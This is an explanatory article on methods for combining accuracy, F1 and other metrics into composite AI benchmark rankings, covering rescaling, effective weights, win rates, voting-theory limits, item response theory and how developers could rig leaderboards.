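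Evaluators who use an all-or-nothing metric such as exact match need enough questions to detect rare successes, especially when they want to show that a model can't do something. They can also report the share of correct steps or tokens. Two models that both score 0% on ten-step tasks may get 20% and 60% of the steps right, and the second needs far less improvement before it can complete a task.

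## What does an average of accuracy, F1 and exact match measure?

Suppose model A scores 85 for accuracy on four-option questions, 40 for token F1 on short answers and 70 for macro-F1 on a task with two equally common classes. Model B scores 75, 55 and 68 on the same tasks. A plain average puts B ahead, 66 to 65. But guessing would earn about 25 points on the first task, none on the second and about 50 on the third. If each score is rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score earns 100, A leads by 53.3 to 52.6.

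| | Accuracy | Token F1 | Macro-F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25 | 0 | 50 | |
| A, raw | 85 | 40 | 70 | 65.0 |
| B, raw | 75 | 55 | 68 | 66.0 |
| A, rescaled | 80.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| B, rescaled | 66.7 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 52.6 |

To get the rescaled scores, the evaluator subtracts the chance level and divides by 100 minus the chance level. The subtraction takes the same number of points from both models, so it can't affect their order. The division widens A's lead in accuracy from 10 points to 13.3 and its lead in macro-F1 from 2 points to 4, but leaves B's 15-point lead in token F1 unchanged. Ranking models by the rescaled average gives the same order as a weighted average of the raw scores, with 31% on accuracy, 23% on token F1 and 46% on macro-F1.

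If all three tasks used accuracy, their plain average would be the probability that the model correctly answers a random question from a randomly chosen task. An average of accuracy, token F1 and macro-F1 can't be interpreted this way, because token F1 isn't a probability and macro-F1 isn't an average over questions.

The two ends of each scale are also uncertain. A coin toss gets a macro-F1 of about 50 on two balanced classes, but always giving the same answer gets 33. If 33 is the floor, A still leads, by 58.3 to 57.9. A score of 100 is often unattainable. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues' human baseline on SQuAD was a token F1 of 86.8. If the evaluator used that as the maximum for the short-answer task and kept the original chance levels, A and B would be practically tied, at 55.36 and 55.34.

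### Nominal and effective weight

A task's nominal weight is the weight it has in the formula, which is one third for each task in a plain average of three. How much the task influences the ranking also depends on how far apart the models are on it. Test theory, the statistical study of exams and psychological tests, has long dealt with the same problem in exams made up of several papers. It measures a paper's influence by its effective weight:

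effective weight of a task = covariance(weighted task score, total) / variance(total)

A task's weighted score is its score multiplied by its nominal weight, and the total is the sum of the weighted scores. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, here across models. A quantity's variance is its covariance with itself, so the tasks' effective weights add up to 1.

If three models score 84, 80 and 82 on one task and 60, 50 and 30 on another, and the tasks count equally, their averages are 72, 65 and 56. The models rank in the same order as on the second task, which has an effective weight of 95%, compared with 5% for the first. When scores on different tasks are unrelated, a task's effective weight is proportional to the square of its spread, so a task with twice the spread has four times the effective weight. When the same models do well on both tasks, the effective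 weights are more equal.

The difference can be large in real benchmarks. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, tested how well 13 models answer financial questions with the help of data tools. They scored each run on nine metrics and took the plain average, so each metric has a nominal weight of 11.1%. (They call this the "effective weight".) Their published scores give these effective weights in the test-theory sense for four of the nine:

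| Metric | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling F1 (did the model choose the right tools?) | 11.1% | 21% |
| Logical progression (did the steps follow a sensible order?) | 11.1% | 19% |
| Redundancy score (did it avoid repeating calls?) | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| Step efficiency (did it need few steps?) | 11.1% | −1% |

All 13 models have redundancy scores above 0.9, so the metric hardly separates them. Step efficiency has a negative weight because some of the weakest models look efficient. Qwen-3.5-9B scores a perfect 1.000 on step efficiency but only 0.109 on tool-calling F1. Cao and colleagues explain that such models call few tools or the wrong ones.

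Effective weight depends on the set of models as well as the benchmark. Without Qwen-3.5-9B, the effective weight of tool-calling F1 falls from 21% to 16%, and that of step efficiency rises from −1% to 4%. An evaluator therefore can't keep each task's influence constant by choosing nominal weights once, because the next models' scores may be spread out differently.

### Four ways of rescaling

The four common methods are:

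chance rescaling = (score − chance level) / (maximum − chance level)

relative error reduction = (score − baseline model's score) / (maximum − baseline model's score)

z-score = (score − mean of all models) / standard deviation of all models

min-max rescaling = (score − lowest model's score) / (highest model's score − lowest model's score)

Each method subtracts one number from a task's raw score and divides by another. For a fixed set of models, choosing a method therefore amounts to choosing task weights, since the divisor determines how much one raw point on a task counts. The first two formulas differ only in their baseline, which is a guesser's score in one and a real model's score in the other.

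#### Chance rescaling

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* documents the chance rescaling used in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, launched in 2024 with six harder benchmarks. GPQA questions have four options, so an accuracy of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/75, or 46.7%. MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, has three parts whose questions have two, five and three options, so the evaluator rescales each part separately before averaging them. MATH and IFEval, a test of following instructions, keep a floor of 0 because a random output would almost never be right.

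Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes the rescaling as equivalent to reweighting the benchmarks. MATH and MMLU-Pro looked hardest on the raw averages, but after rescaling the hardest were MATH and GPQA, because most models did little better than guessing on GPQA. Rescaled gaps also look larger than the differences in raw accuracy. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 19.67 on GPQA and the Instruct version 4.92, which Hugging Face describes as a loss of 15 points. In raw accuracy, the drop is 11 points, from about 40% to 29%.

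The article illustrates the new ranking with two models. One gets 0 on a generative task and 52 on a task with two options, and the other gets 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, but under the leaderboard's rule they become 2 and 5 (the article's own figures differ slightly). The order reverses only because the rule also sets any score below chance to 0. Without that step, the second model's 40 would become −20 and its average −5, so the first model would stay ahead.

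Setting below-chance scores to 0 makes sense if they result from bad luck. On 100 two-option questions, a guesser gets 40 or fewer right about 3% of the time. On 1,000 questions, a score of 40% almost certainly has a systematic cause, such as swapped labels, which the evaluator should look for. The rule also slightly increases guessers' average score, because it raises their unlucky scores to 0 and leaves their lucky ones unchanged.

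#### Relative error reduction

de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2023), in *DUMB*, a suite of nine Dutch tasks, object to the plain average because it treats one point as equally meaningful on every task. A model that improves from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of its errors, while one that improves from 70% to 71% removes about 3%. They therefore average the relative error reduction against BERTje, an early Dutch model. If the baseline scores 80% and a new model 85%, the new model gets 5/20, or 25.

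Whether that is fairer depends on what the scores are for. Someone who wants to know how close a task is to being solved will care about the fraction of errors removed. But for a user who runs both tasks equally often, the gain is one fewer mistake per hundred answers on either task.

With a fixed baseline, adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. However, the weights become very uneven when the baseline scores close to 100 on some tasks. BERTje scores 97.8 on part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on) and 62.0 on the Dutch version of COPA, so one point on tagging counts as much as 17 points on COPA. This affects the order near the top of the leaderboard. XLM-R Large, a multilingual model, beats the smaller mDeBERTaV3 on average error reduction, by 14.4 to 12.8, but trails it on the raw average, by 78.4 to 78.9. XLM-R Large scores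 only 52.2 on COPA, which is barely better than guessing.

Gains in relative error reduction are capped at 100, but losses can be much larger. On DUMB's sentiment task, English BERT-base scores 79.6 against BERTje's 93.3, so its relative error reduction is −203.9. That task alone accounts for more than half of the model's average of −42.8. A model that guessed would get −32 on COPA but about −646 on sentiment.

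The same thing happened in skLEP, where Šuppa and colleagues used the method with SlovakBERT as the baseline. XLM-R Large beats SlovakBERT on six of the nine Slovak tasks, but its average is −11.90. Most of the drop comes from sentiment analysis, where XLM-R Large scores 94.66 and SlovakBERT scores 97.63. The difference is about 31 reviews out of 1,042, which the method converts to −125.41. Without that task, XLM-R Large's average would be +2.3.

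Another model, DeBERTaV3 Large, has the same raw average as SlovakBERT (83.95) but an error reduction of −10.22. Šuppa and colleagues see this as a benefit of the method and suggest that SlovakBERT may be the better choice for balanced performance. That is a reasonable reading, since DeBERTaV3 Large does worse on six tasks. But the method also gives DeBERTaV3 Large −39 for losing 0.9 points on sentiment analysis and only +26 for gaining 9 points on textual entailment, so the size of the gap mostly reflects where the baseline was already strong.

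Most of the Slovak ranking stayed the same despite these very uneven weights. XLM-R Base and the Slovak model HPLT moved ahead of XLM-R Large and DeBERTaV3 Large. The other ten of the 14 models kept their order.

De Vries and colleagues note that the method needs a metric on which errors can be counted, so it doesn't suit scores such as BLEU, which measures word overlap in translations. They argue that averages from different suites aren't comparable in any case.

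#### Z-scores and min-max rescaling

Z-scores and min-max rescaling need no chance level or baseline because they set each task's scale from the models' scores. Z-scores give every task the same standard deviation, and min-max rescaling gives every task the same range. This keeps one task with a wide spread from dominating the ranking, but it also magnifies score differences on a task where all models score between 97 and 98, and those differences may be mostly noise.

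Their other weakness is that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. With only A and B, min-max rescaling gives 100 to the winner of each task and 0 to the loser. A wins two of the three tasks and leads by 66.7 to 33.3. Suppose a third model, C, guesses on the multiple-choice and two-class tasks, scoring 25 and 50, and gets a token F1 of 50. Including C makes the ranges on the first two tasks much wider, which shrinks A's rescaled leads there. B moves ahead by 91.1 to 66.7, although neither A nor B has changed.

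| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 65.0 | 66.0 | B |
| Chance rescaling | 53.3 | 52.6 | A |
| Min-max, A and B only | 66.7 | 33.3 | A |
| Min-max, with C | 66.7 | 91.1 | B |
| Z-scores, A and B only | 0.33 | −0.33 | A |
| Z-scores, with C | 0.12 | 0.72 | B |
| Relative error reduction, baseline scores 80, 50 and 60 | 10.0 | 1.7 | A |
| Relative error reduction, baseline scores 50, 50 and 60 | 25.0 | 26.7 | B |

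The last two rows show that relative error reduction depends on the baseline in a similar way. A's lead on multiple choice counts for more when the baseline is strong there.

Liu and Ren (2026) use a relative scale of this kind in the benchmark they built for *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*. The benchmark tests whether a model reports other people's views when asked what experts think, and takes a position when asked for its own. They rescaled one metric by dividing it by the 95th percentile of the eight tested models' scores. They call this a design flaw, because adding a model can change every score, and recommend a fixed ceiling for the next version.

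### How current composite indices mix metrics

Some current leaderboards still use a plain average. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score over seven Arabic benchmarks. One of them, ALRAGE, asks open-ended questions about a passage and uses a model to grade the answers, while others are multiple-choice tests on which random guessing scores well above zero. At least three of the seven, including a translation of MMLU, consist of exam questions. Models that do well on one of these probably do well on the others, so exam knowledge has a large effective weight in the average.

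A more elaborate mixture is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, in use in late November 2026. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%, divided among nine evaluations:

| Evaluation | Weight | Tasks | What counts as the score |
|---|---|---|---|
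| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 | Elo rating from comparisons between models |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | Share of objectives met, or 0 if the model breaks a rule |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | Share of attempts that meet every criterion |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes) | 15% | 132 | Weighted criteria, or 0 if a required check fails |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 | Share of attempts that pass every test |
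| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | Share of attempts that pass every test |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | Share of correct attempts |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 10% + 5% | 3,000 | Accuracy, and 1 minus the hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 1,000 | Share of correct answers |

None of these evaluations uses a short list of answer options, so chance levels matter much less here than on the Open LLM Leaderboard. However, a model that declined to answer every AA-Omniscience question would still earn the full 5 index points for non-hallucination and none for accuracy.

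The Elo rating needs a conversion, because it has no natural zero or maximum. Elo comes from chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. Artificial Analysis converts it with a fixed min-max range:

rescaled Elo = (Elo − 500) / 2000, with results below 0 set to 0 and above 1 set to 1

A gain of 100 Elo therefore adds 5 points to the AA-Briefcase score and 0.75 to the index. If the range were 1,000 wide instead of 2,000, the same gain would add 1.5 to the index, as if the evaluation's nominal weight had doubled. Because the range is fixed and Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it enters the index, new models don't change the scores of older ones. The company may revise the range as models improve, so that their scores still differ enough to tell them apart.

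Giving credit only for complete success also affects the weights, because it widens gaps between models as exact match does on long answers. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task. If failures were independent, two models that met 95% and 90% of the criteria would score about 52% and 26%, and GDP.pdf would contribute 1.3 index points to the difference between them instead of 0.25.

Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between scores. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, but the index uses only the 40 left after Artificial Analysis removed those that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. If two models both solve the 30 removed problems, and one solves 20 of the rest while the other solves 10, they score 71% and 57% on all 70 problems but 50% and 25% on the remaining 40. The wider gap makes the test more useful for comparing strong models and gives it more influence on their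 order. Each of the 40 problems is worth 0.25 index points, as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions.

The total can hide very uneven scores. In his explainer *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. He also warns that scores from different versions of the index may differ because the tests changed. Version 4.0 replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-5.2 led that version with 51 points, a score that can't be placed on the current scale.

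The equal split between four categories is a judgment about what matters in general. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes that weight the same kind of evidence for specific professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights for each profession on how often a capability appears in its real tasks. The finance and accounting index gives 30% to AA-Briefcase, twice its share of the Intelligence Index. These weights are easier to defend because someone can check them against the work accountants do.

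### When the weights barely matter

In some benchmarks, almost any reasonable weighting gives the same ranking. Cao and colleagues recalculated the ranking of their 13 models after dropping each metric in turn, after changing the balance between metrics calculated by software and those scored by a model grader, and after replacing the average with the median. Kendall's tau with the published ranking never fell below 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed order. The new balances and the median each swapped the models in eighth and ninth place, which had scored 0.589 and 0.585.

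Dropping the redundancy score left the ranking unchanged, but that metric had an effective weight of only 0.7%, so removing it was unlikely to change much. The result for tool-calling F1 is more persuasive, because that metric had the largest effective weight of the four calculated above, and dropping it changed at most one pair in the ranking.

Cao and colleagues rescale grades from 1 to 5 by dividing them by 5, which is a little odd because the worst possible grade then counts as 0.2. If they had set the worst grade to 0, the weakest model's overall score would fall from 0.412 to 0.290 and the strongest model's from 0.788 to 0.740. The order of all 13 models would stay the same.

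One reason for this stability is that the models' scores differ widely, and a model that scores higher on one metric usually scores higher on the others. Claude Opus 4.6 scores at least as high as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no set of positive weights could put Sonnet ahead. But GPT-5.4, in third place, beats Opus on step efficiency and final-answer correctness, so a reader who cared only about correct answers would choose GPT-5.4.

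Liu and Ren got a similar result with eight models. Their composite score adds three metrics and multiplies the sum by a bonus for consistent opinions. They tried equal weights and several other combinations, and removed the bonus. Kendall's tau with the published ranking stayed between 0.857 and 1.000, so at most two of the 28 pairs of models changed order. When they ranked the models by a single metric, tau fell to 0.786, 0.643 and 0.214.

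The effective weights, calculated from their published scores before the bonus, help to explain this:

| Metric | Nominal weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in first-person phrases such as "I think" | 20% | 34% |
| Change in the share of sentences that take a position | 50% | 59% |
| Change in the overall meaning of the answer | 30% | 7% |

The models hardly differ on the third metric, so it has little influence on the composite even with a large nominal weight. The other two metrics have a rank correlation of 0.95, so moving weight from one to the other changes little. The third metric orders the models very differently from the other two (the 0.214), but the composite mostly hides this.

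Liu and Ren conclude that the top four and the bottom two are robust, but they decline to name a winner among the top three, which scored 0.805, 0.782 and 0.781 with overlapping confidence intervals. This is the right way to report the results, because small changes in the weights can change the order of models with close scores near the top, even if the tau for the whole ranking is high.

Both studies also apply several metrics to the same outputs, which makes agreement between metrics more likely. There is less reason to expect a stable ranking from a suite of separate tasks. *DUMB* reports that named-entity recognition had an average correlation of 0.74 with the other tasks, while pronoun resolution averaged only 0.30 and had a correlation of about zero with question answering. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the weakly correlated tasks' small training sets are the cause. If so, giving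 pronoun resolution more weight would make the ranking less reliable. If the task instead measures a separate ability, choosing its weight means deciding how much that ability should count.

For any two models, an evaluator can calculate how far the weights must move before the order changes. In the opening example, B leads A under equal weights because of its token F1. If the evaluator lowers the weight on token F1 from 33.3% and divides the difference equally between the other two tasks, A overtakes B once that weight falls below 28.6%.

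## Do ranks, win rates or other ways of combining tasks work better?

Rescaling changes how much each task counts, but the evaluator still takes a plain average at the end. Evaluators can also replace the average. For model A, with 85 for accuracy, 40 for token F1 and 70 for macro-F1, and model B, with 75, 55 and 68, simple methods give these results:

| Method | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
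| Plain average | 65.0 | 66.0 | B |
| Geometric mean | 62.0 | 65.5 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 58.8 | 64.9 | B |
| Median | 70 | 68 | A |
| Tasks won | 2 | 1 | A |

The geometric and harmonic means are most sensitive to a model's lowest score, which hurts A because its token F1 is 40. The median and the count of wins don't depend on how far A is behind on that task.

### Geometric and harmonic means

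For n task scores x₁ to x_n, the first of these is:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_n)^(1/n)

The harmonic mean is the one that the code benchmark SWE-fficiency takes over its speedup ratios.

The geometric mean compares models by ratios. B's token F1 is 37.5% higher than A's, while A's accuracy is 13% higher than B's and its macro-F1 only 3% higher. Reporting macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 1,000 would multiply both models' geometric means by the same factor, so B would still lead, but it would put A ahead on a plain average.

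Neither mean solves the problem of different chance levels, because subtracting a chance level changes the ratios between scores. After chance rescaling, B's lead on the geometric mean shrinks to 50.9 against 50.4. A model that does no better than guessing on one task would then get 0 overall, however good it is at the others. Both means also need positive scores, but the Matthews correlation coefficient can be negative.

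Shavrina and Malykh recalculated four leaderboards with these means. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE, so they concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE. The order on XTREME and XGLUE stayed the same because the gaps between entries were larger.

The choice of tasks probably explains this better than the choice of mean. SuperGLUE's official average covers eight tasks, but Shavrina and Malykh calculated their means over ten, including two diagnostic sets on which people did much better than DeBERTa, the top model. Humans also lead on the plain average of those ten tasks, by 89.4 to 88.3. Over the official eight, DeBERTa also leads on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1. On GLUE, DeBERTa leads humans by almost five points on the geometric mean of the eight tasks whose scores the paper prints, so the remaining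 three must have raised the human baseline.

### Mean win rate

HELM's designers chose the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks, because its scenarios have different metrics. The method uses only the order of the models on each task, so the ranking doesn't depend on how many points of token F1 equal one point of accuracy, but it does depend on which models take part. Suppose the leaderboard adds two weaker models, C and D:

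| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85 | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| Token F1 | 40 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Macro-F1 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 58 |
| Mean win rate, A and B only | 0.67 | 0.33 | | |
| Mean win rate, with C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | |
| Mean win rate, with C and D | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

B overtakes A although neither model has changed. B beats both newcomers on every task, while A loses to them on token F1.

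Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's two leading models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the weaker Cohere Medium was included. They expect such cases to be common, because developers often release a model in several sizes with similar strengths. The largest version then beats the smaller ones on nearly every task, while rival models lose to the smaller ones on some tasks. A developer could exploit this by entering many slightly worse copies of its own model.

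Win rates also discard the size of the differences. A's 2-point lead on macro-F1 counts as much as B's 15-point lead on token F1. If B had scored 71 on macro-F1 instead of 68, it would have won two tasks to one, although its average would have risen by only a point. A model that beats every rival by a tenth of a point on every task gets a win rate of 1, but a buyer can't tell from that whether the improvement is worth paying for.

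HELM's maintainers eventually stopped using win rates for some leaderboards. The 2025 HELM Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead, because a model's win rate depends on the other models and is sensitive to small differences in scores, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

Grouping tasks can also make the winner less certain. HELM combined 40 datasets into 16 scenarios before it calculated win rates. When Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew new random selections of tasks, the top two models changed places 22% of the time with the grouping and 14% without it. They also found that datasets within a scenario didn't rank models more alike than datasets from different scenarios. Grouping can still make sense if the designers want each skill to count equally.

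### Why no ranking method is perfect

The dependence on other models follows from a general result about voting. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. If a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and combines only the rankings from each task, it can't meet all of these conditions:

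- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.
- The method works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean win rate violates the condition about pairs. The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, because they use more information than ranks. Adding models C and D doesn't change the average scores of A and B, but averaging requires scores that mean the same thing on every task.

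Zhang and Hardt then measured how much real rankings can shift because of changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of a task's correct answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, so it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. They searched for the combination of these changes that altered the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they searched for the weaker models whose inclusion would most reorder the top fifth.

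They compared the results with each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the task rankings look unrelated.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Model pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, top 100 models | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

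The correlation between diversity and the share of reordered pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for benchmarks that use win rates, where missing scores made diversity harder to measure. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking.

These are worst cases, because the search could effectively remove a task by cutting its weight to 1% or less. Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, because weights matter only where tasks rank the models differently.

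### The ranking that disagrees least with the tasks

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, propose the Kemeny consensus, another voting method. It chooses the overall ranking that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of models:

total disagreement = sum over tasks of the pairs that the task orders differently

With A, B, C and D, the order A, B, C, D has 3 pairwise disagreements in total, because token F1 puts A below each of the others. The order B, A, C, D has 4. The Kemeny consensus therefore puts A first, while mean win rate puts B first.

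The method ranks a model first if it beats every other model on a majority of tasks. If two groups of tasks each place one model above another, so does the combined ranking. But finding the best ranking becomes extremely slow with many models, so Colombo and colleagues use an approximation called the Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks. Gordienko and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. In the example, B's ranks add up to 5 and A's to 6, so the approximation reverses the exact result.

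Arrow's theorem also applies to the exact method. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, four tasks rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y on six of the nine tasks, Y beats Z on seven and Z beats X on five, so majority voting produces a cycle. The Kemeny consensus is X, Y, Z, but if Y is removed from the leaderboard, Z moves above X because it wins five tasks to four.

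On real leaderboards, rankings from Colombo and colleagues' method were mostly similar to rankings by average score. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.92 for 105 systems on GLUE, 0.91 for 24 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 for 15 on XTREME. The same system came first each time, but some lower positions changed. On XTREME, the system ranked third by average score fell to sixth.

They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Depending on the setting, reversing two to five tasks was enough for the average to put more than three-quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. Their best rank-based method made that many errors only after 10 or 11 tasks were reversed. This test favours ranks, because the reversed scores usually had a wider spread than the genuine ones. When they removed real tasks at random, their rankings also stayed closer to the full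 ranking than the averages did, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

### How hard is it to rig the ranking?

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the benchmark's test questions. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place under four ways of combining tasks. They assumed that the model gets a perfect score on those tasks and that its scores on the others don't change. They used 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would need.

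| Method | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Pairwise majority ranks a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on half the tasks or more.

The example with four models shows how easily a developer can rig the average. Suppose C's developer trains it on the token F1 task until it scores 100. C's average rises from 56.7 to 73.3, and it moves into first place on both the average and the geometric mean. Its mean win rate rises only to 0.56, behind A and B at 0.67 each, because it still loses to both on the other tasks.

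The advantage of win rates is less clear for models already near the top, which matter more in practice. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place by training on at most five tasks when ranked by average score, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The confidence intervals for mean win rate and pairwise majority overlap.

The study also considers only one kind of manipulation. Mean win rate resists training on test questions better than the other methods, but it is the only one of the four that a developer can manipulate by entering extra copies of a model. Pairwise majority resists both kinds of manipulation, although it can produce circular rankings. On both benchmarks, one model beat every other model on a majority of tasks, so no circle affected first place.

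### Estimating an underlying ability

All of these methods work best when every model has a score on every task. Published results are usually much patchier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To compare models that had taken different tests, they adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers:

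expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its Capabilities Index by estimating one ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

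The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ability rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI's rise would add more than twice as much to a plain average as WeirdML's, while the formula treats both as evidence of the same gain in ability.

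The curve also flattens near 0% and 100%. For a given slope, going from 85% to 95% takes about three times as much additional ability as going from 45% to 55%.

Two models are too few to estimate each task's slope and difficulty. Even if all three tasks in the A and B example had the same slope and difficulty, the winner would depend on the fitting procedure. Averaging the abilities implied by each score puts A ahead, by 0.73 to 0.68. Ho and colleagues instead use least squares to find the ability that best fits all of a model's scores. In this simple case, that gives the same order as the plain average, so B leads by 0.66 to 0.62.

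The formula makes strong assumptions about mixed metrics. It supposes that accuracy, F1 and exact match all rise from 0 to 100% along an S-shaped curve, and that the same ability drives all of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores on four-option questions start at about 25%, and that mistakes in a benchmark can keep the maximum below 100%. A common extension adds the chance level c:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

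*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses this version for 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. These tasks are all multiple-choice and scored by accuracy, so they don't test whether the approach works for mixed metrics.

#### How well do the estimates predict?

The scores predicted by Ho and colleagues' model explained 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is weaker evidence than a forecast would be, because they had used the actual scores to help estimate the abilities.

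They also compared the abilities with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people need to do them. The abilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some agreement is unsurprising, since newer models tend to improve on both measures.

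A single number also describes some models poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An average would hide such specialisation too. Readers can still convert a model's ability on the index into expected scores, because Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark.

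Kearns doubts that one dominant factor represents a general ability. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, but it also correlated with the number of parameters in each model. Kearns therefore added model size to the analysis, replaced the straight-line relationship with an S-shaped curve, and found two large factors, explaining 41% and 36%. However, the curve appears to have caused the split, because using the curve without model size gave nearly the same factors.

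Kearns then left out each task in turn and predicted the strongest models' scores on it. The new method had lower error than an existing approach on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

The data are also a limitation, because many of the scores that Ho and colleagues used come from outside sources, which often tested different models with different software and prompts. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt and wants better infrastructure for making scores comparable. The current index estimates a separate amount of random variation for each benchmark, which reduces the influence of erratic benchmarks but can't correct a testing procedure that consistently favours certain models.

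### Errors that no method can repair

Methods of combining tasks differ in how much one faulty score changes the result. A cut-off rule gave Qwen3.6 0.0% on RedSage-Bench instead of 85.9%. If RedSage-Bench were one of eight equally weighted tasks, this error would lower the model's plain average by 10.7 points and reduce its geometric mean to 0. Its mean win rate would fall by at most 0.125 and its median might barely change, but none of these methods can recover the correct score.

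Ranks help with errors that are the same for every model. Such errors don't change the order of the models or their win rates, except by chance, but they somewhat reduce the task's influence on a plain average.

When scoring errors affect some models more than others, ranks keep any wrong order that results. Suppose A's token F1 is 40 only because it answers in full sentences, and it would get 60 with short answers. A would then be better than B on all three tasks, and every method here should place it first. With the recorded score of 40, the plain average, the geometric mean and the four-model win rate all put B ahead of A.

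Estimating an ability doesn't solve this either. Kearns's approach includes a separate error for each benchmark, which can account for a formatting quirk that affects only one of them. But if a model's formatting habit lowers its scores on many benchmarks, it will also lower the model's estimated ability.

Evaluators have to look for such errors before they combine the tasks. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, extracted answers with both a strict and a flexible rule, to separate what models know from how well they follow a format. Whether they combined the results by score or by rank, the Italian model EngGPT2 placed ahead of four other Italian models and behind GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B. This agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the method of combining, but scores and ranks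 both use the same extracted answers, so only comparing the extraction rules can reveal a formatting problem.
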